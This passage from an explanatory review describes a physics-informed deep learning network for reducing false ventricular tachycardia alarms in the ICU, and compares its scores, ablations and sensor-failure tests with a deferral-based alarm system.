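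### Using the physics of blood flow

Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2026), in *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU*, built the idea of channel agreement into the training of a network for the same VTaC alarms. Besides classifying each alarm, the network has to describe a blood-pressure wave that fits the recording. It does this through a standard model that treats the arteries as an elastic reservoir:

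C dP/dt = Q − P/R.

Here P is the pressure in the reservoir, Q the flow from the heart, C the elasticity of the arteries, and R the resistance of the smaller vessels downstream. An electrical artefact produces no blood flow, so features that respond to artefacts should make the pressure wave harder to reproduce. The extra task is needed only during training.

Both research groups used a score that counts each missed genuine alarm five times:

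score = 100 × (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5FN),

where TP and FN are the genuine alarms that the system keeps and silences, and TN and FP are the false alarms that it silences and keeps. The blood-flow network scored 85.1, against 80.1 for the best earlier system. Syed and Yasaei's network, with a single threshold and no deferral, scored 83.3, with a 95% interval from 78.5 to 86.8. The blood-flow result lies inside that interval, so the evidence doesn't establish which network is better.

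The table shows how the systems trade false alarms against missed detections. The blood-flow network's share of false alarms is estimated from its published precision.

| System | Genuine alarms silenced | False alarms silenced | Statistical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syed and Yasaei, with deferral | 1.5% | 75% | Yes, under its assumptions |
| Syed and Yasaei, single threshold | 2.9% | 82% | No |
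| Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues | 4.2% | about 87% | No |

The physics may contribute little to the blood-flow network's success. Adding artificial noise and the physics task raised the score from 80.8 to 85.1. Replacing the physics with an ordinary network that reproduced the pressure wave gave 84.2, and scores varied by a point or two between training runs. The error in the reproduced pressure waves fell by only 2% to 3% during training, and only 36% of the recordings included blood pressure. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues argue that the physics still steers the network away from artefacts, but the small difference between the two versions is weak support for that.

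Their test of broken sensors is more useful to a designer. Removing the blood-pressure signal lowered the score by 1.3 points, while replacing it with random noise lowered it by 5.0. For the optical pulse signal, removal lowered the score by 4.9 points and noise lowered it by 6.4. A system that compares channels therefore benefits from a quality check that switches off a bad channel.

Syed and Yasaei's rule for keeping, suppressing and deferring alarms needs only a probability for each one, so a hospital could apply it to the blood-flow network too. The hospital would have to set aside labelled alarms that the network hadn't seen in training, and the limit would hold only while new alarms resembled those set aside.
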